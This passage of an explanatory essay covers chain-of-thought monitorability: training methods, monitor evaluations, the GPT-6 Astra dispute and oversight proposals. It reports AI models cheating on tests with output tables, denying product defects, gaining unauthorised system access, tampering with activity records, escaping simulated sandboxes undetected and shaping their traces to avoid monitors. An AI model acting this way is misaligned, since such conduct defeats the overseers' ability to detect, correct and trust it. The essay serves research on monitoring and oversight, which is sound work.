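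The second task was to repair faulty programs. The reward depended only on tests that the model could see, and models learned to pass them with a table of the expected outputs. After ordinary training, the traces described a normal search for bugs and almost never mentioned the table. With CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT, the table often appeared in the trace before the answer. The models still cheated, and they passed only about 32% of the hidden tests under any method. The gradient mask did not affect disclosure here, although it had helped in arithmetic.

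Finally, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without hints and added wrong hints only in the test. CoT Gradient did not reduce accuracy or make the model less likely to follow a wrong hint. However, the model's traces continued to reveal the hint, while the ordinary model's traces revealed it less and less. The gradient measures also showed more dependence on the trace in all three tasks, but they are weaker support than the edits in arithmetic because they register only tiny changes.

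### Making traces more informative

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward traces for carrying information about the output that the question alone doesn't provide, a quantity known as conditional mutual information. For each question x, the model writes n traces and outputs. The reward for the i-th trace z and its output o is:

> r = (1 / length of o) × [log p(o | x, z) − log (average of p(o | x, z′) over all n traces z′)]

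Suppose there are two traces, and a one-word output has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.59. If the traces had no effect on the output, the two probabilities would be equal and the reward would be 0.

The calculation uses the model's own probabilities after swapping one trace for another, so it rewards influence on the output as well as clues for an outside reader. But it can't detect influence when every trace leads to the same output. If all the traces for the candle problem ended in 8, the reward would be close to zero, even if the model had computed each 8 from a written 4.

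Training concentrates on the least informative traces. A penalty also discourages the model from changing what it does after a given trace, which makes it costly to develop a private code. Anwar and colleagues tested the method mainly on models whose traces earlier training had made less informative:

| Model and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service model: replies that deny a known product defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
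| The same model: denials that a monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Programming model: programs that cheat on the tests | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| The same model: cheating programs that a monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| The same model: programs that really work | 11.2% | 48.6% |

The false alarm rate for the programming model stayed low, at 3.9%. Rewarding the model for longer traces, until they were about the same length, raised detection only to 3.9%, so length doesn't explain the gain. In a separate experiment, the researchers first shortened GPT-OSS-120B's traces to save computing time. The new training then recovered 56% of the resulting loss in legibility and coverage on hard science questions, while keeping 80% of the time savings.

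The researchers also swapped traces between the versions of the programming model from before and after the new training. The old version already wrote correct programs when given traces like the new version's, and it made little difference which version wrote the program after a given trace. The trace therefore strongly influenced the program even before the new training, which worked mainly by changing what the trace proposed. Tests that cut traces short also showed that the trace influenced the output more after training, for both the programming and the customer-service model.

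The evidence is weaker for models whose traces nobody had degraded. Anwar and colleagues used Du and colleagues' method to count traces with at least one consequential passage. On ethical judgements, the share rose from 15% to 18%, and from 24% to 32% when the prompt suggested an answer. The margins of error overlap, and the traces had become about twice as long, which made them more likely to contain such a passage.

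On three safety benchmarks, the new training made it easier to predict from an unfinished trace whether the reply would be safe. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. Yet the traces' measured influence on the replies did not increase. After training, the model less often wrote a plan to comply with a harmful request without carrying it out, so the traces misled the monitor less often.

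## What this means for the oversight of AI systems

Someone overseeing an AI system may care more about whether reading a trace helps to catch misconduct than about how the trace relates to the network's computation. Companies increasingly use models as agents, which carry out long tasks using tools, and developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) describe how OpenAI's internal agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to computer systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

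A common safeguard is to have one model monitor another. The monitor reviews the other model's actions and the reasoning text used to plan them, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If something looks harmful, software can block the action, substitute a safer one or refer the case to a person. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, AISI, May 2026) distinguishes this live monitoring from audits before a model's release and investigations after an incident.

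Traces help with all three. According to Korbak and colleagues, when models exploit flaws in their training tasks, their traces often contain explicit remarks such as "Let's hack". A trace can also show that a software bug caused a model to fail a test, or that the model had identified the task as a test. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident, wrote that the investigation had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

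### Catching misconduct without a full account

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability broadly enough to cover actions, outputs and any other available evidence, so a system could remain monitorable even if its reasoning traces became useless.

A trace can score high on faithfulness and low on monitorability, or the reverse. The loan model that approved Canadians and rejected Americans relied heavily on its written reasoning, yet a monitor looking for discrimination by nationality would have found nothing in any single trace. The candle trace was the reverse, because it mentioned an answer sheet, which a monitor could notice, before going through arithmetic that the model didn't use.

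Monitors also learn more from an incriminating remark than from its absence. Suppose that 1% of an agent's runs involve misconduct, and that incriminating remarks appear in 30% of those runs and in 1% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented, but they show how the probability of misconduct changes once the monitor has read the trace:

> remark present: (0.01 × 0.30) / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 23%
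>
> remark absent: (0.01 × 0.70) / (0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 0.99) = 0.7%

The remark raises the probability from 1% to 23%, which justifies a closer look. A clean trace lowers it only from 1% to 0.7%. Korbak and colleagues likewise argue that where a model doesn't need to think out loud, monitoring can catch some misconduct but can't provide strong evidence of safety.

### Why traces may be monitorable, and why this may not last

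The paper by Korbak and colleagues is a joint statement by about forty researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI. They give two reasons to expect chains of thought to be informative. On hard enough tasks, the model has to use the text as working memory, which they call necessity. Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, which they call propensity. Propensity is the weaker basis for safety because training might remove it, or a model might override it.

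The argument from necessity depends on the most dangerous acts, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, requiring a lot of planning. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for many severe risks but call it an open question. Xin's box-tracking results fit this argument, but the maze models show that text a model needs to write may not mean what it seems to. A model may also need to write down its working on a hard task without needing to state its purpose. Korbak and colleagues accept that the visible reasoning in such a case could look harmless while the incriminating part stays hidden.

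They also list several ways in which developers could lose what monitorability they have:

- Much more reinforcement learning on outcomes could make traces drift away from readable language.
- Rewarding traces for being short, tidy or inoffensive could make them less accurate.
- Rewarding only the final output can still affect the trace, because the same network writes both.
- New architectures could let models reason at length in hidden states.

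In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki writes that the second danger was the main reason OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users when it released o1-preview. OpenAI wanted to protect the reasoning from pressure to look acceptable and, secondarily, to stop competitors from training on it. Its rule has been to reward outcomes and not the reasoning, so that a model has no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of its chain of thought. But hiding traces from the public also prevents outsiders from checking them. Korbak and colleagues saw merit in both publishing and hiding traces, and recommended neither.

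### Reading traces compared with reading actions

*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025) tested how much traces add to what a monitor can learn from an agent's actions and final output. The researchers built 13 evaluations spanning 24 environments. In some, which resemble the hint experiments, they change something in the agent's situation, and the monitor has to find evidence in the trace of why the behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few valid solutions, which experts list in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps the agent took. In the rest, the monitor has to predict a property of the result that the researchers can check, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

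OpenAI scored the monitors with the square of the G-mean that Hase and Potts used, so a monitor that detects 80% of cheating programs and clears 90% of honest ones would score 0.72. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. They also improved faster when the researchers let them reason for longer. Most of the leading models of the time were fairly monitorable, though their chains of thought revealed little on Scruples, a test of whether models adapt ethical judgements to please the user.

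Agents that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Developers can therefore choose between a large model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can reach similar capability with more informative traces, but it either costs more to run for the same result or is slightly less capable. OpenAI calls this drawback a "monitorability tax".

Asking the agent a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint, also helped the monitor, but it helped less when the monitor saw only the agent's reply and not its new reasoning. The agents evidently disclosed more in their reasoning than in their answers, as did the models in Young's hint experiments.

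Monitorability rose early in two large reinforcement learning runs and then changed little. OpenAI cautioned that two runs were not enough to rule out a decline at larger scales, and that models may behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

That assessment changed when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, OpenAI disclosed that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. The Stack reported that Astra can also lower its chance of being detected when the prompt mentions a monitor or tells it to avoid one.

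The system card measures "controllability", which is how often a model can follow instructions about what its trace may contain. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded only 1.7% of the time and Sol 16.1%, but Astra did so 60.9% of the time. OpenAI wants this figure to be low, because a model that can't shape its trace on request probably can't do so for its own purposes. OpenAI also concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra deliberately underperforming on a test.

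Monitors that read both the trace and the actions still worked reliably in practice, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could disguise reasoning it needed to write down. When a task included extra mathematics that the model was supposed to hide, a monitor looking for unrelated mathematics always found it.

TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that Greenblatt found it extremely concerning that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems without writing out its reasoning. After the unconfirmed report that Astra is a looped transformer, he warned that a natural next step would be to increase the hidden computation until models did nearly all their reasoning there. Pachocki replied that "confused reporting" could start a race toward models that can't be monitored, with other developers abandoning readable reasoning because they believe OpenAI already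 has. TNW notes that both men had signed the 2025 paper.

Researchers disagree more about the cause of the decline and where it will lead than about the decline itself. Tomek Korbak, who was then at OpenAI, attributed it to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or to training that acted directly on the traces. He was still "deeply worried", according to The Stack, because OpenAI has no good substitute for reading traces. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki gives three causes. The first is that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise those messages, so it's harder to keep training away from the reasoning. The other two are that models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and that they can do more without writing anything.

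If OpenAI is right about the cause, the outlook is worse in one respect, because a developer can give up a looped design but is unlikely to stop making models more capable. The change was fast enough that something else may also have contributed. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* is by forecasters who had expected models to manage 30-minute tasks without written reasoning by the end of the decade, and Astra seems to have reached roughly that level in 2026. An unusually large gain in general capability could also explain the speed. Only OpenAI can compare Astra with an otherwise identical model that lacks whatever changes OpenAI made.

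Researchers also disagree about how much to invest in traces. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that traces were always too fragile to be a long-term safeguard, and that relying on them would give false reassurance. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied to views of this kind that traces are the best tool available today and that losing them would be a major tragedy. Both can be right, since Achiam's argument is a reason to develop other methods but not to discard this one early.

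### What makes models harder to monitor

OpenAI examined the causes more closely in a study of 10 November. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, used no-CoT capability and controllability as proxies for monitorability. They found that no-CoT capability improves with some architectural changes and with lower perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

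> perplexity = exp(average training penalty per token)

A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Next-token training aims solely to lower this number, so the most routine kind of progress also makes models less dependent on writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text by other models can increase controllability. The researchers conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning traces.

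These findings give some support to both sides of the Astra dispute. Architecture can matter, as Greenblatt feared, and so can better pretraining, as OpenAI maintains. The published summary doesn't show how much each contributed to Astra's decline.

The finding on reinforcement learning seems to conflict with OpenAI's result from the previous December, but the earlier study measured how often monitors caught a behaviour, while the later one measured whether a model could control its trace when asked. A model may have that ability and seldom use it, which is one reason the researchers call their proxies imperfect. Training may also have changed. According to Korbak, controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models.

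AISI's findings of 2 December extend the concern beyond OpenAI. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures. Without writing any working, Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes or less. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without being told to.

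Another AISI experiment tested monitors that read only actions. The models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of theirs, and an unidentified newer model, code-named DERWENT, did so in 32%.

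The 45% figure measures how often Mythos escaped undetected once it tried. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, but the undetected escapes show that an overseer who loses access to informative traces can't simply rely on monitoring the model's actions instead.

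AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions. OpenAI says that its agents have tried to tamper with records of their own activity, although their reasoning in those cases remained transparent.

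### When the governing rule is unknown

Overseers want to know how a model will behave in situations they have not tested, and for that the governing rule matters. Suppose a model passes 3,000 safety tests without a failure. A standard rule of thumb puts its failure rate, with 95% confidence, below this limit:

> 3 / number of tests = 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

The limit applies only if the situations the model encounters in use resemble the tests. "Behave well" and "behave well when this looks like a test" fit the same 3,000 results, just as Quine's two grammars fit the same sentences. The second rule is plausible. In 96% of runs in one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This doesn't show that it would behave worse if it didn't suspect a test, but it makes a clean record harder to interpret.

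A model may also learn a narrower rule than its developers intended. Pachocki writes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident kept to one boundary from their training, not manipulating people, but took other actions that went against the spirit of that training. A test that covered only manipulation would have missed those actions. He adds that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how models generalise and are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. For now, they have to run experiments to check how each model generalises, and OpenAI has mainly done so by reading the model's traces.

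A correct explanation is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, because the model can give one whatever procedure it used. Claude, for example, added 36 and 59 by one method and then explained the sum by describing another, carrying the 1. If a model with a sound procedure gives a convincing explanation 99% of the time, a model with an unsound one does so 90% of the time, and both kinds are equally likely beforehand, then reading a convincing explanation raises the probability of a sound procedure only from 50% to 52%. Explanations are better evidence when an unsound procedure would make them wrong, for example on problems too hard for the model to solve without writing out its steps.

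Audits that treat traces as the model's actual reasons can therefore mislead. A rejected American who followed the loan model's stated reasons and cut his spending would have been rejected again. To find the rule, an auditor would have to submit paired applications, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. That method works even if the model writes no reasoning, but the auditor has to think of the right attribute to vary. A trace that mentions an unexpected factor can suggest one.

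### Proposals

Korbak and colleagues want developers to evaluate monitorability and publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards. Their proposed tests include measuring how well a model can reason without writing anything, so a developer who followed both recommendations would disclose its model's no-CoT capability. An overseer could then judge which harmful tasks the model might carry out without leaving evidence in the text. However, the figure wouldn't cleanly separate tasks the model can do this way from tasks it can't, because Astra's estimated success rate falls only gradually as tasks get longer.

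They also want the scores to influence decisions. If monitorability fell during training, a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model. A developer that chose an architecture without readable reasoning would document that choice. They think a small loss of monitorability might be worth accepting if supervising the reasoning greatly improved a model's behaviour. OpenAI's system card for Astra says the company won't accept further losses beyond a limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour generalises, but it doesn't specify the limit.

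According to TNW, companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must already send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market. The report covers evaluations, safety measures and the findings of external evaluators, and includes five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. TNW observes that inputs and outputs are what remains when the reasoning no longer appears as text. Such samples would help an outsider check a model's behaviour but not find out what produced it.

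Another approach is to monitor hidden states directly. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for internal use whose first layer is probes on the network's activations. The next layers are a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally people. Pachocki wants to combine such probes with reading traces, and to train monitors with direct access to the network's internals on a much larger scale.

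Monitors that probe a model's hidden states could detect a plan that the model never writes down. But a probe can also find information that the model doesn't use, and developers need examples of known misconduct to train it. Its output is also harder for a person to check than a sentence in English. Anwar and colleagues instead train models to write more informative traces, which would keep the evidence readable but wouldn't necessarily make it complete.

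Outside experts also need access to the models. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes a secure workspace, discussions with employees and rules on publication and conflicts of interest. If the assessors see the raw traces and can publish what they find, this could let outsiders check the traces while still protecting them from public pressure.

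Pachocki doesn't think voluntary measures will be enough. He proposes that independent auditors, governments or international bodies enforce mandatory safety standards for continued development. Until such standards exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, because he believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.
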